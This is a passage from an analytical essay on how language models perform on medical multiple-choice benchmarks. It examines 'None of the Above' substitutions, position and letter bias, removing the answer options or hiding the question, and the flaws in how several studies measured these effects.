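A model that only compares the options it is given can still cause harm outside exams. A patient might ask a chatbot whether the pain in his calf is a pulled muscle or a cramp when it is actually a blood clot. The model would choose one of the two, however much information about clots was in its training data.

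### Reluctance to reject

Models may also avoid NOTA because of its wording, regardless of how they judge the other options. Exam questions rarely include it. Tam and colleagues found it in about 2.5% of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the replacement option's wording. In the JAMA cases with the correct answer removed, GPT-5.2 chose the replacement 50.7% of the time when it read "None of the Above", 25% when it read "I don't know", and 20% when it read "I need assistance". The patients and distractors were the same throughout, so a lack of clinical reasoning can't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on human feedback, which rewards models for being helpful, but they didn't test this.

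But the three options don't mean the same thing. A doctor who is sure the patient has a disease missing from the list can truthfully choose "None of the Above", but not "I don't know". Some of the difference may therefore reflect a correct reading of the words.

The same problem is more serious in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38.2% of the questions and GPT-5 for only 19.2%, although GPT-5 had done better on the original questions. The researchers treat every other choice as a hallucination. But replacing the correct option removes no information from the question. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and the options don't include vitamin C, there is still enough information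 to determine the answer, so the new option is false. A good reasoner might well hesitate to choose it.

GPT-5 chose the new option less often than GPT-4o, but its confidence ratings were more cautious. Its average stated confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% on the altered ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 18.6% of the altered questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

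A training experiment by Tam and colleagues gives better evidence of reluctance. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions in which NOTA was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and a comparison copy without any NOTA questions. The comparison copy scored 63.2% on ordinary questions and 28.5% when NOTA was the correct answer. The copy trained with NOTA questions, using a method that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, scored 63.6% and 57.7%. Its score on ordinary questions was almost the same, so it probably learned little new subject matter and mostly learned when to choose NOTA.

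The practised model had also learned to choose NOTA too often. When NOTA replaced a distractor and the original correct answer was still there, it scored 54.7%, compared with 64.1% for the other model. The average score over both kinds of NOTA question still rose from 46.3% to 56.2%, so the training did more than make the model choose NOTA indiscriminately.

A high score on questions where "None of the Above" (NOTA) is correct can be misleading on its own. Guo and colleagues offered NOTA only where it was correct, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100% on those questions. They write that every model did much worse when NOTA replaced the original answer, but their detailed results contain an exception. On MedQA with three distractors, Llama 3.1 8B chose the original answer 62.1% of the time when it was present, and NOTA 78.2% of the time when it was missing. GPT-5.2 chose NOTA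 74.0% of the time, but the smaller, older Llama model probably doesn't reason better about medicine than GPT-5.2 does. A fair test would also need to offer NOTA in questions where it is wrong.

### Why mathematics suffers less

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option and 35.0% when it replaced the correct one. The drop varied widely by subject, whereas models that simply avoided the phrase should avoid it in every subject. The paper's summary gives a drop of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics. The body of the paper gives different figures, 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics, but the drop is much larger for business ethics in both.

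The researchers suggest this is because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics question before it looks at the options. If the result is 42 and 42 isn't on the list, NOTA must be right. In business ethics, a model usually has to compare the options, and one of them will always look best. This pattern fits a habit of choosing the least wrong option better than it fits a general aversion to NOTA, although a model with a mild aversion might still choose NOTA when it is sure of a calculation.

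Some of the difference may come from the questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide which questions were suitable for NOTA, and it agreed with human judgement on 72.4% of a sample of 200. It presumably made mistakes less often in mathematics than in ethics, where a distractor can be partly right.

Medical questions vary in the same way. A model can calculate the dose of a drug for a child of a given weight before seeing the options. Many diagnosis questions can also be answered without the options, as when a good doctor could name chlamydia. Questions about the next step in treatment are closer to business ethics questions, because several steps may be reasonable and only the best one is marked correct.

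### People find these questions harder too

Education researchers have studied NOTA for decades, and Tam and colleagues review some of their results. In a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, students' average score fell almost 20 points, from 61.4% on ordinary questions to 41.8% when NOTA was the correct answer. On the 68 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost less than that, and the other four models lost more. The comparison is loose, since the students answered different questions and started from a much lower score, but it shows that a fall of this size isn't peculiar to LLMs.

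In other settings, people are also reluctant to reject every option. Eyewitnesses at a police line-up tend to pick someone even when the culprit isn't there, as the psychologist Gary Wells described in 1993.

None of the researchers who ran these tests gave their altered questions to people. It would help a great deal to have a few dozen doctors answer both versions of the 68 MedQA questions. If the doctors' scores fell by 5 points, GPT-4o's 37-point fall would look like a real deficiency, but if they fell by 25, that would suggest the format caused most of GPT-4o's fall.

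NOTA questions can still separate strong candidates from weak ones. Exam designers measure this with a discrimination index, the share of top scorers who answer a question correctly minus the share of bottom scorers who do. In a 1990 study by Rich and Johanson, the index was nearly the same for questions with and without NOTA (0.581 and 0.584). Among the LLMs that Tam and colleagues tested, it was higher when NOTA was the correct answer (0.469 compared with 0.374 in science and mathematics). So models that do well on NOTA questions generally do well overall, which would be surprising if the scores reflected only an arbitrary tendency to avoid the option.

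### Longer reasoning and newer models

The small falls for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini suggest that training a model to reason at length makes it better at rejecting wrong options. Other evidence is mixed. When Guo and colleagues asked their 17 models to reason step by step, the average rate at which the models chose NOTA over three distractors rose by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. When the correct answer was among the options, accuracy hardly changed on MedMCQA and MedQA and fell by 2.0 points on the JAMA cases. Written reasoning therefore seems to help more with rejecting wrong options than with recognising the correct one, but the effect is modest.

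Warner and colleagues found no such benefit on Med-HALT, a collection of tests for medical hallucination that the makers of MedMCQA published in 2023. One of its tasks requires a model to recognise that "none of the above" is the right answer. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort improved the models' scores on all but two of the medical benchmarks, and this task was one of the two. The researchers ran Med-HALT only once per model, so small differences could be due to chance.

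Newer models seem to be better at these questions. With three distractors, GPT-4o chose NOTA in 59.0% of the MedQA questions and 29.8% of the JAMA cases in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, compared with 74.0% and 50.7% for GPT-5.2. The gap between finding the key and rejecting the distractors also narrowed, from 29 to 18 points on MedQA and from 39 to 28 on the JAMA cases. The researchers call this gap the "humility deficit" and conclude that it gets worse as models grow, which is roughly true within some families of open models, such as Google's Gemma 3, but not from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2.

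The strongest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

### What is left for familiar answers

The models may rely on familiar answers, which would produce drops in accuracy like those in the experiment on the 68 questions. If a model chooses "Reassurance" mainly because the phrase often follows descriptions of healthy babies, it will choose the option with the next strongest association when that phrase is removed. But a model that understands the case and picks the least wrong option would make the same choice. Headlines such as The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* present the first explanation as established, but the data don't distinguish between the two.

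NOTA is also a poor test of memorisation. A model that remembers the correct answer word for word could notice that it is missing and choose NOTA. Bedi and colleagues describe replacing the correct answer with NOTA. If NOTA kept that answer's letter, a model that remembers only the letter could do even better, because its memorised choice would still be right.

A model can also reach the correct answer through a mistake. In the altered question about the man with painful urination, it might wrongly conclude that he has a kidney stone. Since kidney stones aren't on the list, it would choose NOTA and be marked correct. Educational researchers have long complained that students, too, can earn credit for NOTA without knowing the right answer.

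The chains of thought could help separate these cases. If a model wrote that the man probably has chlamydia and then chose tuberculosis because chlamydia wasn't available, the failure would lie in how it used the options. If it never mentioned chlamydia, that would be better evidence that it depended on the word being listed. Bedi and colleagues had all six models write out their reasoning, but they report only whether the final choices were correct.

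## Changing the order and labels of the options

Moving the correct answer from A to C leaves a question about as hard as before. The patient, the correct answer and the wrong answers stay the same, so reordering the options avoids most of the problems that come with "None of the other answers". A model has position bias if it favors an option because of its place in the list or its letter. This bias is often strong in older and smaller models. In the strongest current models it is usually small and can explain very little of their scores on medical exams.

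### A preference for a letter

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three general question sets. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. Meta's LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the answer was always C (74.2%) and worst when it was always D (60.9%).

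An option's letter and position normally go together, since B is always second. To separate them, the researchers first mixed up the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. GPT-3.5's accuracy still varied about as much from letter to letter. They then removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0 on MMLU, so most of the bias was a preference for certain letters, which is a simple case of token bias. Some of the other models still preferred certain positions, and in two Llama 2 models the imbalance grew slightly on some question sets.

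For most of the models, the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the letter tokens, without having the model write anything. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that such studies examined only the first token, so they don't show whether a model's written answers are equally sensitive.

### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues explain the bias with a formula in which two quantities multiply:

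observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for that letter × support for the option beside it

The prior is the model's preference for the letter before the content of the option counts. The support is how well the model thinks the option answers the question. Suppose that a rather unsure model gets the question about the man with painful urination, with tuberculosis printed as A and chlamydia as B:

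| Option | Content support | Letter prior | Product | Observed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.112 | 44% |
| B. *Chlamydia trachomatis* | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.072 | 28% |
| C. Systemic lupus erythematosus | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 14% |
| D. *Treponema pallidum* | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 14% |

The model picks A, although its support for chlamydia, option B, is higher. Dividing each observed probability by the letter's prior gives about 1.09 for A, 1.41 for B and 0.70 for each of C and D. Rescaling these numbers to add up to 1 recovers the original support values, and B has the highest.

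An experimenter can estimate the prior by rotating the options through four orders, so that every option appears once beside every letter. The model gives A a probability of 44% when it stands for tuberculosis, 53% for chlamydia and 31% for each of the other two. The experimenter then takes the geometric mean of each letter's four probabilities (the fourth root of their product). Every letter has appeared with the same four options, so the content affects each mean equally and cancels out when the means are compared. The mean for A is exactly twice that for any other letter, which matches the priors of 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others.

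This procedure, which Zheng and colleagues call PriDe, doesn't require the correct answers. They found that they could estimate the prior from as few as 5% of the questions, then apply it to the rest with almost no extra computation. On average, the correction reduced the bias and raised accuracy.

According to the formula, if the prior for A is twice as high as for each other letter, the best-supported option loses to the option labelled A only if it has less than twice that option's support. A model that gave chlamydia a support of 0.80 and tuberculosis 0.10 would choose chlamydia under any letter. The experiments fit this pattern, since the model usually had little confidence in the answers that PriDe changed, and the new answer was typically one of its original top two.

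### Changed answers without a favourite letter

A model's answers can change with the order of the options even if it doesn't favour any letter. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) therefore measures sensitivity to order separately from a preference for particular positions. For example, a model unsure about the man's diagnosis might choose chlamydia in one order and tuberculosis in another, but choose all four letters equally often over a whole exam.

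*Bits or permutations?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, from the skew, which measures how unevenly the model chooses letters on those questions. Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate correlated with accuracy and uncertainty, while the skew correlated with the model's prior preference for certain letters. A high flip rate may therefore mainly show that a model doesn't know the answers.

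According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), reordering the options on a law school admission test changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the results for the strongest models and 25% to 30% for small ones. But the small models went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so their accuracy hardly changed.

A model may also answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice. Warner and colleagues checked for this on M-ARC, a small set of medical questions. Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points between runs with different option orders, but by only 2 points between runs with the same order. GPT-5.1's scores varied by 5 and 3 points respectively, so much of its variation may have been chance. Across the medical benchmarks they tested, changing the order generally affected smaller models more.

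### Shuffling medical questions

*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) tested DeepSeek V3 on six medical question sets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. The model averaged 66.70% with the options in their original order and 67.02% after they were shuffled. If it had remembered many answers by their letters, its score should have fallen, although an average can hide opposite changes in the individual sets. It could still have remembered the text of the answers, which shuffling doesn't change.

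Another experiment used triage questions, in which the options range from less to more urgent care. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that when the letter of the advice changed, three models still chose the same advice in 64% to 82% of cases, and they chose the same letter about as often as chance would predict. This shows that the models responded to the content of the options, but it doesn't show that they used the facts about the patient.

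Some developers have used shuffling to improve scores. Medprompt, a prompting method from 2023, has a general-purpose model answer each question several times with the options in different orders and takes the most common answer. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medprompt combined this with worked examples chosen for each question and chains of thought that the model had written itself, and that it matched or beat specialised medical models on standard benchmarks. These results don't show how much position bias the model had, because voting over several attempts can raise accuracy even if the order stays the same.

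Yuan and colleagues tried a similar method on descriptions of epileptic seizures. Seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had to judge which of seven brain regions a seizure came from. Each model answered five times, with the regions either in a fixed order or reshuffled for every answer. The researchers measured performance with weighted F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms for each region and gives common regions more weight. Shuffling changed the score by less than 1.5 points for five models. Mistral 7B's score rose by 4.4 points and Phi-4's fell by 10.8.

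The drop in Phi-4's score might mean that position bias had been helping it. The correct region was the temporal lobe in 56% of cases, and the paper lists that region first. If the fixed prompt also listed it first, a preference for the first region would have raised the score.

Preferences for particular answer words can inflate scores in the same way. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) translated 1,000 PubMedQA questions into Swedish and found that many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe". Leaning towards "yes" raised scores because it was the correct answer to a large share of the questions. Newer models had a weaker preference for "yes" and tended to score lower. OpenAI's o3 got 40.6%, compared with 53.9% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, although o3 did better on the Swedish doctors' exam (87.7% against 79.1%). The same formula could describe this bias,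 with a prior for each word instead of each letter, but reordering the options would not remove it.

### Three large drops that need care

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) restructured exam questions, for example by having models list every true statement or by replacing the correct answer with "None of the answers is correct". Accuracy dropped by 28 to 31 points. Yuan and colleagues also cite these drops as the result of controlling for option order and guessing, but the figures don't measure the effect of order.

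Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, reordered the options in 4,183 MedMCQA questions and gave them to MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google. They report that it changed its answer 59.1% of the time on average. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% when they shuffled the options, and to 20.2% when they moved every option along by one place. These scores are suspiciously low. A model that ignored the content would score about 25%, and in another experiment in the same paper, MedGemma 4B averaged 45.1% over four option orders on 1,000 questions.

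One possible explanation is that the first experiment graded the reordered questions using the old answer letters. Suppose the model chose the same answer content every time. After a shift by one place, all its correct answers would count as wrong and about a third of its wrong answers would count as correct, for a score of about 17%. After a random shuffle, the score would be about 25%. The reported scores are only slightly higher than these. If this is what happened, the 59.1% may be unreliable too.

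A similar doubt applies to the result for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026). Its accuracy on 200 MedQA questions fell from 76.5% to 32.0% when the researchers shuffled the options, and it picked the same answer, regardless of its letter, in both orders 28.5% of the time. But a model that relied so little on the content of the options could not have scored 76.5% on the original order just by favouring one letter. It would have had to memorise the correct letters for most of the questions. This is possible because MedQA is public, but a mistake in matching the answers to the reordered options seems at least as likely.

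### A cue in the worked examples

Position bias can also come from the prompt. Lasik and colleagues found that models tended to choose a letter that appeared in the instructions only as an example of the answer format. When they removed the example and restricted the models to valid answers, the score of Meditron3 70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. Part of that gain may come from the restriction, which prevents badly formatted answers. The largest model they tested, Qwen3.5 122B, scored 0.7 points lower with the new instructions.

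Worked examples can also bias a model toward one option letter. When Sadanandan and Behzadan put three solved questions before each new one, MedGemma 4B chose A 76% of the time, up from 46% without examples. A was the correct answer to only 32% of the questions.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this effect deliberately in three much stronger models: GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put three worked examples, all with the correct answer B, before each of 100 MedQA questions. The correct answer to the new question was also B in one condition and a different letter in another, where a model that followed the pattern would get the question wrong.

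The models almost never followed the cue. When B was wrong, GPT-5 and Claude chose it 2% of the time and Gemini 1%. Some of these choices may have been ordinary mistakes, since a model that gets 10% of questions wrong and spreads its errors evenly over three distractors would choose B about 3% of the time without any cue. Compared with the control condition, Gemini's accuracy was 7 points lower when the answer was B and 10 points higher when it wasn't, the opposite of what the cue should have produced. No model's explanation mentioned the position of the answers. An explicit hint about the answer influenced the same models much more.

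This experiment tests whether a model copies a pattern from three examples, not whether it already prefers a letter or whether its answer to a particular question depends on the order of the options. A model could fail to copy the pattern and still choose A whenever its answer was uncertain. Detecting that would require giving the models each of the 100 questions with the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, ideally without examples. The sample is also small. If a model chose B in 2 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 7%.

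### When two options are nearly equal

Earlier studies found order effects mainly where the options were similar in quality. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) therefore used similar options, asking models which of two or three job applicants was strongest and which paint colour was best for a child's room. With the models set to give their most probable answer, the colour in the favoured position won almost every time in 35 of 36 combinations of model and quality level. The researchers had selected pairs in which the order changed the choice, so this shows how strong the effect can be, but not how common it is.

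If a model has no preference between two colours, always choosing the first does no harm. To test whether the models simply had no preference, Yin and colleagues made their output more random and repeated each comparison many times in both orders. In eight of twelve pairs, the model chose one colour significantly more often overall, so it had a real but weak preference that the order could override. For example, if a model rates one colour at 5.0 and another at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2, the model chooses the lower-rated colour whenever it comes first.

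This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that the letter prior mostly affects answers the model is unsure about. But the models also tended to favour the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor. PriDe's formula assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the content of the options, so it would not fully correct this bias. Voting over different orders can also fail, because a model that always picks the first of two options gives each half the votes.

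Most exam questions have one option that is clearly best to someone who knows the medicine. A doctor who asks a chatbot to choose between two reasonable antibiotics gives it a much closer choice. The order of the options could therefore matter more in practice than exam results suggest, although none of these comparisons involved medical decisions.

### How much of a medical score position can explain

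If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that chooses by letter alone scores 25%. But in the MedMCQA questions that Sadanandan and Behzadan used, a model that always chose A would score 32.2%. A preference for one letter therefore can't produce a score of 90% or more. It is more likely to lower a good model's score by making it miss questions it would otherwise get right.

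The most detailed measurements for recent models come from MMLU, which is only partly medical. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer under each letter in turn and calculated the gap between a model's best and worst letter:

| Model | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
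| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

The researchers ran all of these models without their extended reasoning modes. They say models that reason at length show almost no position bias, but they tested only two DeepSeek models in that mode. The effect on an ordinary exam should be smaller than the gap, because some correct answers fall under the model's best letter and others under its worst.

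Position bias therefore probably changes a strong model's score on an English medical exam by no more than a point or two in either direction. It could matter more in other languages. Even with a chain of thought, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English.

High scores can also hide position bias. *Bits or permutations?* reports that a 2026 study by Tamba tested four models on every order of the options and could detect the bias only where their accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. When a model gets nearly every question right, few questions are close enough for an option's letter to change its answer, so the same model might show a clear bias on harder questions.

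## Hiding the options or hiding the question

Shuffling the options changes the position of the correct answer, but a model can still recognise it. Some researchers therefore remove the options, so that the model has to produce the answer itself. Others show the options without the question to find out how much the options reveal about the answer. In two large comparisons from 2026, models scored 20 and 31 points lower on medical questions without options. Those drops overstate how much the models depend on the options, because models also lose points when they can no longer guess from a list, when a question makes no sense without its options, and when the grader rejects a reasonable answer.

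### The same questions without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, once with the four options and once without them. Without the options, a model would have to write "chlamydia" or an equivalent term for the man with painful urination. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer matched the answer key. The researchers left out PubMedQA because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so hiding them changes little.

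Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer options were removed. The drop was 28.7 points on MedQA, 28.4 on MedBullets and 35.6 on MedMCQA, and it was highly significant for every model. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both versions, but its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 65.9%. Exam scores also made small models look closer to large ones than they were. The larger model from each developer outscored the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without them.

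### Allowing for lucky guesses

A model that has no idea of the answer still gets about one question in four right when it sees four options, and almost none when it sees no options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use a measure that allows for this:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the model's accuracy with options, A_FT is its accuracy when it answers in free text, and k is the number of options. E stands for exploitation, the researchers' term for the accuracy a model gains from seeing the options. The formula compares the model with an imaginary candidate who chooses correctly whenever she could have produced the answer herself and guesses at random otherwise. Her expected score is A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k, and E is how far A_MC exceeds that.

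Nananukul and Kejriwal don't report E, but we can calculate it from their averages. The imaginary candidate would score 50.9% plus a quarter of the remaining 49.1%, or about 63.2%. The models averaged 82.3%, so E is about 19 points. Blind guessing would explain the other 12 of the 31 points.

The table gives the same calculation for each model. The last column, also calculated from the paper's figures, shows how the number of tokens per question changed when the researchers removed the options.

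| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points | E in points | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 15 | −70% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 15 | −52% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 17 | −76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 19 | −48% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 19 | −25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 19 | −35% |
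| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 19 | −69% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 17 | −77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 15 | −77% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 23 | −91% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 25 | −89% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 25 | −89% |

Allowing for guesses changes some of the comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly 9 points more than GPT-5.6 Luna, but E is about 15 for both. Llama could answer far fewer questions on its own, so a lucky guess could help it on more of them.

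The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most by either measure. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the options. Another possible explanation is that these models stopped reasoning step by step when the options were removed. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and 180 without them. Both figures include the question itself, so without options the model can have written little more than a short answer. The three models whose token use fell by about 90% also had the three largest drops in accuracy. If they did stop reasoning step by step, the experiment changed both the options and the amount of reasoning. The token counts are not fully comparable, because those for multiple choice include PubMedQA's long abstracts, but there are too few abstracts to explain a difference of this size. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma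 4B's drop was 28.4 points, the same as the average.

E also depends on the assumption that a model either has the answer or guesses at random. Suppose a model ranks gonorrhoea as the most likely diagnosis for the man with painful urination, with chlamydia a close second. This is a sensible mistake, because gonorrhoea also spreads through unprotected sex and doesn't grow in a routine urine culture. In free text, the model would answer "gonorrhoea" and get no credit. In the exam, gonorrhoea isn't an option, so the model would choose chlamydia and be right. The formula would count this as exploitation, although the model chose chlamydia because of the patient's symptoms.

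### How reasoning models use the options

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 question sets, mostly in mathematics, science, economics and general knowledge. MedMCQA was one of the 15. They compared four main formats:

- **Options only.** The model never sees the question.
- **Question only.** The model reasons and answers in free text.
- **Question, then options.** The model reasons about the question first and sees the options only when it has to choose.
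- **All together.** The model sees the question and the options before it starts to reason, as in an ordinary exam.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw both the question and the options than when they saw only the question. Reasoning models generally had the highest values of E. Some of the largest had lower values than smaller ones, partly because they did well without options. OpenAI's o3 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly in free text, which left little room for the options to improve its score.

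Choosing the option closest to its own wrong answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. A model does this when, for example, it makes a small mistake, gets 41.7 and picks 42 from the options.

The format that shows the question before the options helps explain the other cases. Models without built-in reasoning first reasoned about the question, then saw the options and gave a single letter. A question counted as correct if either the free answer or the letter was right, and scores were adjusted for what each model could score from the options alone. All but one of the models tested this way still did better when the options were there from the start. These models must have used the options while reasoning, for example by putting each value into an equation to see which fits.

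These results may not transfer well to medicine. A program graded the free answers by comparing numbers and formulas, and the researchers left out questions it couldn't grade. The program probably wouldn't treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same answer. The newest models tested, such as o3 and Qwen3, date from April 2025.

The wrong option a model picks is also often a misleading guide to its mistake, according to the conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*. A model that believed the man had gonorrhoea might settle for *Treponema pallidum* because it too is sexually transmitted. An examiner would then wrongly conclude that the model had confused chlamydia with syphilis.

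### What else makes a free answer harder

Checking each option against the findings, for example by rejecting lupus because it fits them poorly, is a kind of reasoning. Doctors do the same thing when they work through a list of possible diagnoses, though they usually have to make the list themselves. A model that scores high with options and low without them may therefore be good at testing hypotheses and worse at thinking of them. That would be a clinical weakness, but it isn't the same as following surface cues.

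People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it. Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't test doctors on the questions with the options removed, so it is unclear how much of the 31-point drop is specific to models.

Some questions can't be answered without options. One MedMCQA question reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and there are countless true statements about that tooth. Another asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing. The key is CRISPR, but zinc-finger nucleases are also a correct answer, and a judge that compares answers with the key would probably reject them. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no step to remove such questions, which may be one reason the drop was largest on MedMCQA. Raman and colleagues removed every question that referred to its options or stopped in mid-sentence, which left only 62.8% of the questions in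 the main group of question sets. They probably removed some usable questions as well. Lasik and colleagues turned Polish exam questions into open ones only where the structure of the question allowed it.

Grading is the other difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, made few obvious mistakes. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the key word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong option. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. The 49 included all 25 rejections in the sample, but with so few, up to about 11% of all rejections could still be wrong, which would understate accuracy by about 5 points. The judge also had to decide only whether an answer matched the key, so a medically reasonable answer that differed from the key counted as wrong even when the judge made no mistake.

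The drop was much smaller when doctors did the grading. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, gave two models 162 cases with up to ten options each, and then without options:

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.4% | 80.9% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 88.9% | 1.8 |

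Neither drop was statistically significant. With ten options, E would be about 4 points for DeepSeek R1 and 1 point for Gemini 3 Pro. In free text, Gemini correctly answered eight questions that it had got wrong with options. The doctors judged 17 of Gemini's 18 wrong free-text answers clinically reasonable, for example because they reflected newer guidelines or an equally good treatment.

This experiment probably understates the effect of the options. The researchers ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Gemini's open-ended answers cited 22.5 references on average. The models may have looked up the medical facts or even found the questions, which are public. The prompt also asked for alternative diagnoses in addition to a main one, which could have made a lenient grader more likely to accept an answer. Only one doctor graded most answers.

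*ROUNDS* (2026) compares diagnosis with and without answer options. Seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without them over five sets of cases. On one set of skin cases, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%, and two medical models, Med42 70B and Med42 8B, lost 40 and 42 points. On another skin set, GPT-5 mini got every case right with the options and 84.8% without them. Diagnosis questions normally make sense without their options, so unanswerable questions are unlikely to explain these drops. But many rashes fit more than one disease, and the options show the model which of those diseases the examiner had in mind.

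The format matters less if the aim is only to rank models. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), 23 models answered questions about hospital discharge summaries, and their scores with and without options correlated at 0.948. The models were given the relevant records, so this mainly tested reading. But the rankings in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment were also similar across formats, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. The top four models were the same in both formats, while MedGemma 27B fell from fifth to eighth.

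The 19 points left after accounting for guessing are best read as an upper estimate of what the options contributed in that experiment, because some of them reflect strict grading, unanswerable questions and shorter reasoning. The results in *ROUNDS* make it unlikely that these problems explain the whole difference, so models probably name diagnoses less reliably than they recognise them.

### Answering without the question

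A model that sees only the options and still does better than chance can't have used the patient's symptoms. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from ARC (school science questions), MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 did best on ARC, at 55.7%, where guessing would have scored about 25%.

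When the models saw only the options, letting them reason first improved their scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. With the full question, it helped in at least 25 of the 36. More reasoning effort only slightly raised GPT-5 mini's score on the options alone. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, found that every reasoning model did better on the options alone than every non-reasoning model, but those models also differed in size, age and training. Balepur and colleagues compared each model with itself, which better isolates the effect of reasoning.

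To learn how the models did it, one of the researchers read 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC questions, half from correct answers. Some of the strategies were shallow. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another question had a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. That was correct, since the hidden question asked which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

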